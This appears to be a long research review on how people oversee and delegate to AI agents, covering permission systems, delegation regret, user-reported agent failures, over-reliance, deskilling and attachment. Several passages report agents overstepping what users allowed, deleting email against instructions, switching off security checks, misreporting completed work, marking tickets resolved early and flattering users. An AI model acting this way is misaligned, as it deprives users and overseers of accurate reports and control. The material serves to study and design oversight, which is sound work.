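The figures are the share of people who got the correct result. In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. Only editing the plan could fix this, and even then few people succeeded. The alarm plan needed no changes, and people who edited it often made it worse. The Japan plan also needed no changes, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct the choice sometimes did.

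Correcting the agent's actions helped more consistently than editing its plans, though neither reliably improved results across all six tasks. Both made the work more demanding and left people less confident. Reviewing a plan can't prevent mistakes in carrying it out, and about a third of the results were wrong even when the plan was good.

The flawed plans looked convincing. Among people who couldn't edit them, only 3–21%, depending on the task and group, said they didn't trust the plan to produce the correct result. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". These figures make people look slightly too trusting, because one flawed plan still gave the correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was often reasonable.

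GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, and current agents can perform several actions for one step of a plan. The currency error was also technical, and people may be better at spotting a plan that books the wrong weekend, because they know which weekend they want. But better models write more convincing plans, so the remaining errors may be even harder to see. A useful plan for a beginner would list the choices that depend on what they want and leave out most of the technical steps.

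### When people write the rules

Rules that users set in advance avoid both repeated prompts and long plans. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including messages, a trip to the airport and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

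One group approved every action. In another, an automated reviewer let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
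| Automated reviewer, then user | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Setting a rule may have made them feel that they had already been careful, but the experiment can't show this. The difference between the rules and the automated reviewer could be due to chance. All three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's feeling of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

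Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have wanted. Participants also had none of their own money or messages at risk in the simulation.

Beginners who can't predict future cases leave every decision for later. Programmers tend to make the opposite mistake. By June 2026, almost half of the people who used Claude Code from a command line had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Experts who are tired of prompts may grant too much permission at once.

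The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment blocked 60% of unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers, who had more technical knowledge, caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The experiments differed too much to compare directly. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were ones they might refuse. Still, the gap suggests that asking a few clear questions can improve oversight more than expertise can.

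### Choosing how to oversee an agent

Experienced users seldom rely on one method. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Each method asks something different of the user:

| Method | Effort | What the user needs to know | Protection against harm |
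|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | High, and grows with every action | What the action will do | Can stop harm before it happens, if the user is still paying attention |
| Approve a plan | One longer review | Whether the plan fits their wishes and will work | Can stop a bad approach, but not a mistake in carrying it out |
| Set rules in advance | Some at the start, then little unless the rule is "ask" | Which future actions would be unacceptable | Stops whatever a firm rule forbids, even when the user is away |
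| Review afterwards | Can wait for a convenient time | What a good result looks like | Works only if the user can undo the harm |

Reviewing work afterwards suits programmers particularly well because they can run tests on new code and restore an earlier version if it fails. Users can't test an email to a landlord in the same way, and reviewing it after it has been sent doesn't undo it. Designers of consumer agents therefore can't assume that their users will move from approving steps to reviewing results as safely as programmers do.

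An agent has better reason to ask for approval when an action can't be undone than when it is technically complicated. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service for developers appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would show eight prompts per 1,000 actions. The share is probably higher for personal agents, since almost half of the actions Anthropic studied were software engineering, but users would still have far fewer prompts to read.

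For actions between these extremes, Yan suggests a short countdown before the agent continues, or a chance to undo the action. These options work for moving a calendar entry, but they can't replace approval when a mistake would be serious, because the user may not be looking at the screen.

Current products don't always let people combine these methods easily. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

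Suppose someone asks Cowork to clear out a folder of 1,000 old files. They could give it access to that folder alone, with permission to move files but not delete them. Cowork would then propose a plan, such as archiving everything from before 2020, which the user might change to keep their 2019 tax records. Cowork could then move the files without asking about each one, and the user could check the archive later. Only permanent deletion would need separate approval, with a list of the files to be deleted.

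## Three 2026 studies of what people delegate and what they regret

Three studies from 2026 examine how people decide which actions an agent may take on its own, such as moving old files but not deleting them, and what bothers them when an agent departs from those decisions. The evidence comes from students using a working agent, complaints posted by people who already had one, and a survey about hypothetical agents.

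### Twenty students and an email to a professor

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five tasks to complete with OpenClaw. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The documents were invented, and the email task used a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

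| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | Moderate | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

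The students wanted OpenClaw to ask first far more for the email than for any other task. Pochampally and colleagues think this is because the email was irreversible and another person would see it. Privacy and stakes don't explain the difference, because the assignment check had the same privacy risk and higher stakes but the lowest score in the last column.

They classed the assignment check as irreversible too, since a student may not be able to take back a wrong submission. But OpenClaw only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, so the email was the only task in which the agent itself did something that nobody could undo. Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies irreversibility and visibility separately, which would help show which matters more. For example, researchers could have an agent permanently delete a private file and post a public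 comment that the user can remove.

### Regret without a mistake

Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. All 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student thought it had done a good job but still considered it risky to send an email unchecked. Another admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still expected it to wait in case they wanted to add or remove something.

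That last comment makes it harder to say that the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to write and send an email, so OpenClaw did what the student asked. But the student couldn't have approved the wording, because it didn't exist yet. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant to write to their landlord to give notice would usually expect to see the letter before it goes out.

The students' dissatisfaction seems to have come mainly from the missing approval, but the quality of the email may have contributed. The email task scored 3.70 for success, while every other task scored at least 4.30. The researchers asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which encourages people to mention worries, so we can't conclude that all 20 regretted sending the email. The ratings in the last column are better evidence, because the students answered the same question after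 every task and gave a high score only for the email.

Eight students were also surprised to find that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. Several were concerned that it had read unrelated financial documents while searching for the tuition deadline.

These results suggest that an agent should search, compare and plan without asking, but show users each email before sending it, even when they have said "send". It should ask for permission to draft emails separately from permission to send them. Saving a schedule doesn't need an approval prompt, but the activity log should list every file the agent opened or created, so that users can see what it did without another prompt.

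All the students did the tasks in the same order, so the email came straight after a harmless file search, which may have made it more surprising. The students also knew far more about technology than most people. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be at least as cautious, but the non-programmers in Yan's experiment often approved unrequested actions even when the agent asked. Novices may want an agent to ask them first but still not judge its requests well.

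### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked at a much wider range of problems. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They used a language model to find "agentic delegation failures", cases where an agent handles a task differently from what the user expected. The definition excludes tasks the agent wasn't capable of doing.

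The search found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Mittal and colleagues sorted them into 23 types and seven groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent ran a language model on each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have worked |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
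| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but it had missed one |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The user wanted only recommendations, but the agent rewrote the text |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with great confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | The agent marked support tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed it |

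Delegation regret fits best in the autonomy boundary group, which includes failing to ask before an important action (4.2% of all reported failures) and asking unnecessarily (1.2%).

These figures don't show how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and many of the posts came from programmers or people running models on their own computers. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

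Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% of complaints to 21%, while the share involving wasted time or resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as agents became better at following instructions, people gave them longer jobs, which offer more opportunities for waste. That is plausible, but the shares must add up to 100%, so a fall in one raises the combined share of the others.

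### The failures that are hardest to notice

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, most of them software engineers or researchers. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Each participant then read short scenarios about five types of failure, and they recognised many more from their own experience. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A company that only asks customers whether their agent has made mistakes will therefore miss many of those mistakes.

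People considered the most serious failures the hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness, and exposing information scored 4.14. Users can see flattery on the screen, but they may never learn that an agent switched off a security check. An approval prompt can't help if the agent never shows one, so the software should block these actions itself.

Unnecessary questions scored only 1.93 for seriousness, but each scenario described a single example, and the harm of needless questions builds up with repetition. The low score therefore does not necessarily support asking more often.

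### How users repaired the damage

One participant's agent changed more than it should have. The participant compared the files before and after, discarded all the changes and made the correction by hand. They then started specifying exactly what the agent could change and checking its work themselves instead of trusting its summary. Another participant stopped an agent that was making a design too complicated. They later told it not to write any code until they had agreed on the scope, and set limits on time and retries.

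Both had thrown away the agent's work, but neither considered the failure very serious, and both would delegate again. A customer's willingness to keep using an agent is therefore poor evidence that it saves them time.

The long-term remedy people proposed most often was changing the agent's instructions (36% of remedies). People tended to suggest tighter permissions for agents that had overstepped, and manual checks for agents that had misreported their work. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions than those who had experienced one.

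Mittal and colleagues consider the experienced users' remedies more practical. Instructions are easier to change, but an agent may not follow them. Summer Yue had told her agent to wait before deleting her email, and it didn't. For serious failures that are hard to notice, the remedies suggested by people who had only imagined the failure may be better.

People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. Perhaps failures sound worse than they are, but Mittal and colleagues recruited only frequent users of agents, so anyone who had given up after a serious failure would be missing from the sample.

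Consumer agents need built-in versions of some of the repairs that programmers make for themselves. By default, an agent should stop and report back after spending a set amount of time or money without progress. For example, an agent searching for flats shouldn't retry a failed login all night.

The activity log should also compare the result with the request. Programmers have tools that show every change to a file, but someone who asks an agent to update 15 phone numbers probably has no such tool. The log could show "15 requested, 14 changed", with the software counting the changes instead of relying on the model's report. Mittal and colleagues recommend organising such records around the user's goals and including evidence such as screenshots.

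### What people would hand over, and what they would keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey included 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area. Participants imagined an AI that could do the whole task and chose how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

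| Area | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Most answers fell between the extremes, with 16% choosing "none" and 15% "the entire amount". People were most reluctant to involve AI in mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted none. In communication, 25% would hand over the whole task.

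People wanted the agent to do more if they trusted it more, had already used AI for the same task, or expected it to save them money. Those who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do less. A more capable agent wouldn't necessarily change their minds, because they value doing the activity themselves. Someone who loves planning holidays may want an agent to watch flight prices but still want to choose the route. An agent could ask which parts of a task the user enjoys before offering to do all of it.

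Privacy concern had no separate effect once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for trust and other factors. This doesn't mean that people are indifferent to privacy, because if fear for their data makes them trust an agent less, the effect may be counted under trust. Privacy concerns were strongest for mental health and personal finance, so an agent should exclude both from its general access by default and ask for them separately when a task needs them.

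### The conditions people set

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some help how they would want the AI to do each task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66% described assistance such as suggestions or explanations, 48% described the AI carrying out the task itself, and about a quarter included both.

The balance between action and assistance depended on the task. For appointment scheduling, 77% of answers asked the AI to act, although one person wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". For support during emotional distress, 92% described assistance, such as being a sounding board for problems. Other people wanted page numbers for research findings, or proof that an agent had cancelled a subscription. The log could provide that proof by including the company's confirmation as well as the agent's report that it was done.

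Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work while the person keeps control of important decisions. Some of their figures support this. Participants rated their trust in a team of a person and an AI at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 3.02 for an AI alone. But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision.

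### Imagined agents and working ones

Communication was among the areas Wheeler's participants were most willing to delegate, but the Virginia Tech students trusted OpenClaw least when it sent an email. Few survey respondents asked for a right of approval in their written answers, while almost all the students wanted one.

Differences in method explain some of this. The survey's average for communication combined five different tasks, and people answering an open question don't list every condition they care about, whereas the students rated their wish for approval directly. People who imagine an agent handling their messages may also picture a finished message they are happy with, and think about checking the wording only after an agent has sent something without showing them. If so, many new users won't think to turn on a preview, so it needs to be on by default.

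Using a working agent doesn't always lead people to restrict it more. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw or tried to. Some users kept giving it more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent.

Ma and colleagues distinguish between gates (limits set in advance), records (which the user can check afterward) and requests (which the user must answer while the agent is working). Users described gates and records as little trouble, but complained about requests that repeated a question or appeared where they couldn't answer them. One person kept getting permission prompts for things they had already told the agent to do. Another had a single rule, "nothing sends without a human", and made only that one decision.

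This helps explain why the students wanted to approve actions while other users disliked prompts. A preview of a finished email comes at a predictable point and gives the user something new to judge, whereas a request to open a folder the user has just named does neither. However, these conclusions come from a close reading of 240 excerpts. The larger analysis counted posts rather than people, so a few prolific users may have influenced it heavily.

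Even a well-timed preview helps only if people read it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of agents said they checked more carefully when more was at stake, but put finishing the task first when they were short of time. Some checked only whether the agent had finished or whether the result looked plausible. An email preview should therefore make the recipient, attachments and any promises easy to spot.

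### Which findings may hold for novices

All three studies relied on people who know AI well. Among Wheeler's participants, 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and 62% had a positive attitude toward it. In an August 2026 survey reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI. The public may therefore want to delegate less than Wheeler's averages suggest. The order of the tasks is more likely to hold for the public, since people don't need to understand AI to see a difference between booking a train and discussing their grief.

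Novices may share the students' objection to the unseen email, because anyone can imagine regretting a message. The repairs that Mittal and colleagues describe are much less likely to apply to novices, because the user must notice that something is wrong, know what the agent changed and be able to restore it.

### Studies that follow people for weeks

None of the three studies followed the same people over time. Oh and colleagues used scenarios that spanned a week, but participants read and judged them in less than about an hour. A few other 2026 projects lasted longer, but most were small.

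*HiMe* (2026) is the most relevant to novices. Nine people without technical backgrounds used a health agent with their own wearable devices for two months. They rated its proactive help 4.56 out of 5. The fit of its personalised plans scored lowest, at 4.00, and a few people found that scheduled plans adapted slowly when their routine changed. The participants were volunteers, and they gave these ratings only at the end, so the results don't show whether they delegated more or less over time.

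Two other projects did observe changes. In *VisionClaw* (2026), people with an agent in their smart glasses first asked it simple questions about the weather, news and products. Weeks later, after they had connected more services and the agent had stored more information, they also used it for briefings based on their calendar, email and notes.

In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues studied six blind people who used a guide robot in a museum in three separate weeks. When people blocked the way, participants could speak to them or press a button to have the robot do it. Participants increasingly left this to the robot in noisy or crowded places but kept speaking for themselves in quieter ones. A museum robot is very different from an agent with access to email, but the result suggests that experience can make people more specific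 about when they delegate, as well as more willing to do it.

WRKdefined's *navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative ai* describes a ten-month study of more than 1,000 people in the US. Their willingness to delegate to AI fell, especially for personally meaningful activities, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable. This account is second-hand and concerns generative AI in general, so it is weaker evidence about personal agents than the study's size suggests.

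People's preferences can move in either direction, so an agent shouldn't treat their first-week choices as permanent. It could use the log to suggest changes. If a user has read and approved 30 routine replies to the school without editing any, the agent might offer to send such replies without approval, provided the user still corrects mistakes elsewhere. It should be just as ready to offer less help: "You rewrote nine of my last ten messages to your sister. Would you rather write these yourself?"

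## Long-term use: reliance, skill and independent judgement

Months of help can change a person as well as what they choose to delegate. Suppose an agent has handled someone's insurance, bills and awkward emails for a year. They may now accept its suggestions without checking, be unable to make a claim alone, or feel attached to it. Each effect can occur without the others. A retired insurance broker might approve every suggestion unread and still know exactly how to compare two policies. Different design choices could also drive each effect:

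| Effect | Example | Design choice that could drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on the agent's answers | Accepting the suggested policy unread | One recommendation with one button to accept it |
| Losing a skill, or never learning it | Being unable to compare two policies alone | Doing the whole job out of the user's sight |
| Emotional attachment | Feeling sad about switching to a rival agent | A warm manner, a name, a face and a long shared history |

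### Four weeks of daily ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

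Surveys measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four. However, participants who chose to use ChatGPT for longer did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in.

That second result doesn't show that longer use caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups but did not randomly assign how long they used the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Participants who trusted ChatGPT more were also more emotionally dependent on it, but trust could be a cause or a consequence of dependence.

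The trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 remained after exclusions, mostly for missed tasks and surveys. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, says that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes and that the researchers did not test memory or custom instructions.

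We can learn even less from the study about agents that act for people, because its participants held conversations and did not hand over their email or shopping. The surveys measured feelings and social life, so they would not have detected that someone had forgotten how to dispute a bill. Time spent chatting is also a poor measure of reliance on an agent, because a person who has delegated all their bills may exchange only two messages a week with it.

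### What researchers have found since

A later analysis of the same trial did find an effect of conversation type, on a different measure. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, looked at whom participants would choose to talk to about personal matters. Participants answered separately about AI and people, so the figures for each group can add up to more than 100%:

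| Assigned conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

An agent that only books restaurants may therefore have little effect on whom its user confides in. But personal agents also handle messages to family and plans after a breakup, which can easily lead to personal conversations. Participants' answers show only their stated preferences, so we don't know whether they confided in their friends any less.

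In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of a warm manner. They altered a language model's internal activity to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

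At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the friendly versions felt sadder about parting from them, by 6 points on average, and were more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a formal one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

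The friendly versions didn't improve emotional or social health, and people found them no more helpful. For an agent that mostly runs errands, warmth may make users more attached to it without making it more useful. Attachment peaked with moderately friendly versions, and the typical 2025 model was fairly close to that level of friendliness. Giving the model access to earlier chats mostly had no effect, although it made people see the AI as slightly more like a friend.

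*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between people who used a companion chatbot and people who played word games. Both groups did their activity for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks.

Longer use may have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and links sustained use for companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned, and they chose to use the service themselves, so the finding is a reason for concern rather than proof of harm. It may also apply less to an agent that monitors an internet bill, because Character.AI's main purpose is companionship.

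### When users give up their own judgement

People can also rely on an AI to decide what is true, what is right or what to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" in three categories:

| Category | What a severe case looks like |
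|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or provides made-up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly leaves moral judgements to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life |

These ratings measure only the potential for harm, because a conversation seldom reveals a person's real values or what they did next. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts severe cases at 1 in 1,300 for reality distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion, with value judgement distortion in between. Anthropic says Claude's influence on such matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

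The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Messages that agents write to friends and family fall under relationships, the riskier subject.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred and found action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. In one group of cases, people sent messages that Claude had written to partners, former partners or relatives, then regretted it. "It wasn't me" was a typical reaction. These people had a chance to reconsider before they pressed "send", which they would not have if an agent had standing permission to send messages for them.

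The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret a message never return to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also imprecise. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" is just one level from "severe".

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often with signs of regret. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, probably because they didn't know it was false.

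A company that trains an agent on immediate ratings may therefore reward it for taking over decisions. Memory can add to the problem, since some models agree with users more when given profiles of them.

### What help does to skill

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking for AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, people who had asked for help did worse than those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

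In an experiment reported in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different ways to practise mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher during practice than those without AI. In the exam that followed, with no AI available, they scored 17% lower than the same group because they had got the practice answers without learning the method.

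People can also lose a skill they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

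AI help doesn't always have this effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Signs of AI use during practice were associated with slower improvement for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two elite competitions that ban AI. Perhaps these competitors used AI to practise more, while others used it to avoid practising.

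None of this research involved household paperwork. A personal agent could have a stronger effect, because a student at least reads the chatbot's answer, while someone whose agent switches their insurance may never see the policies it compared. Companies wouldn't easily notice this effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data record what people accomplish with AI but not what they could do without it.

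### Names, faces and voices

Muse now has an animated face for video conversations and its own email address, according to gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars, email addresses* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta makes Muse agents speak* (2026) reports that Muse can also answer aloud in a voice the user selects. OpenAI likewise presents each dot as an individual helper with its own computer.

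A character can help novices understand an agent by reinforcing the familiar idea of a helper. A name also makes it easier to tell who did what, as in "Muse moved the run to Friday". Bell found that Muse took little learning to start using, but its single chat window may explain this just as well as its character. No experiment has yet compared the same agent with and without a character.

The argument against giving an agent a character is that it suggests abilities and loyalties the agent may not have. A user who thinks of Muse as a friend may assume that it would mention a cheaper shop, even though Meta earns nothing from it. In *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, Fear (2026) also finds the cute avatar infantilising.

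Experiments give this objection partial support. In the UK trial, friendly versions moved people's view of the AI from "tool" toward "friend" by 14 points out of 100, one of the largest effects Kirk and colleagues found. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. People trusted the empathetic version more, but weekly changes did not differ significantly between versions, and 18 participants dropped out. If a warmer manner raises trust without improving results, some of that trust is misplaced.

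A humanlike voice seems to matter less than what the agent says. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants disclosed more about themselves in text than with either voice. So choosing a voice for Muse may be fairly harmless, but an agent that says it missed you would be more concerning, even in text.

### Accountants, calendars and agents

People have long handed tasks to other people and to tools without losing their independence. Few people who hire an accountant could complete a complicated tax return themselves, and this isn't usually seen as a failing. People also keep calendars so that they don't have to remember every appointment. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill but can still go where they want.

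Relief from chores can also widen a person's choices. Someone who cares for a disabled parent and saves three hours of paperwork a week can spend that time on work, friends or sleep. Other people would never have done the task themselves, so they lose no skill when an agent does it. If someone has overpaid for insurance for ten years because the forms intimidate them, an agent that switches them to a better policy saves them money.

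The comparison holds best when the user chooses the goal and can tell whether the result is good. Users can easily notice a missed appointment or a higher bill. The comparison also holds better when someone else can take over. A client whose accountant retires can take the same records to another one, but a user who leaves their agent may lose years of stored preferences.

The comparison with an accountant is weaker where the agent's maker doesn't owe the user a similar duty. Accountants in many countries need qualifications and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. Clients also usually pay their accountant directly, whereas Meta plans to charge the businesses that sell through Muse.

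The comparison with hiring a professional such as an accountant fails when the user loses the skill needed to supervise the agent. A user who can't read an insurance policy can't tell that the agent has picked one that excludes floods. The comparison also fails when part of a task's value comes from doing it oneself. An agent that writes every apology to a user's sister takes over part of the relationship, which an accountant completing a tax return does not do. Deciding what to want is also something of value to do oneself, and a goal-tracking agent can influence those decisions through its plans.

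### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy for over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy hard thinking.

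An agent should therefore save this method for decisions that matter. Before showing three insurance policies, it could ask, "What do you most need this to cover?" A user who answers "floods" can then judge each policy by how well it covers them. Asking a similar question before every coffee purchase would teach people to answer without thinking.

For learning skills, hints work better than answers. Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students a tutor that offered hints, written with teachers' help, instead of solutions. These students scored 127% higher in practice than those without AI, and the later harm largely disappeared, although they did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI. A personal agent could offer a similar choice: "Shall I dispute this bill, or show you how?" Many people will want the first option, which is sensible for a bill they may never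 dispute again.

Making help slightly harder to get may also reduce its use. In the puzzle experiment, people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get. A delay can encourage a student to think, but it only annoys someone who has a bill due that night.

The proposed remedy for attachment is less tested. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI encourage people to contact others when a conversation becomes emotional. ChatGPT already did this in the MIT and OpenAI trial. An automated classifier found reminders about the value of human connection in about 23% of its text messages. Participants' preferences still moved toward AI, though they might have moved further without the reminders.

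Better evidence supports a plainer manner. People in the UK trial became less attached to the formal versions and found them more engaging as the weeks passed, so a company might lose fewer users than it fears. The coldest version went too far, since about 16% of those who chose to say goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the others. A polite, businesslike default would avoid both extremes, and users could still choose a warmer character.
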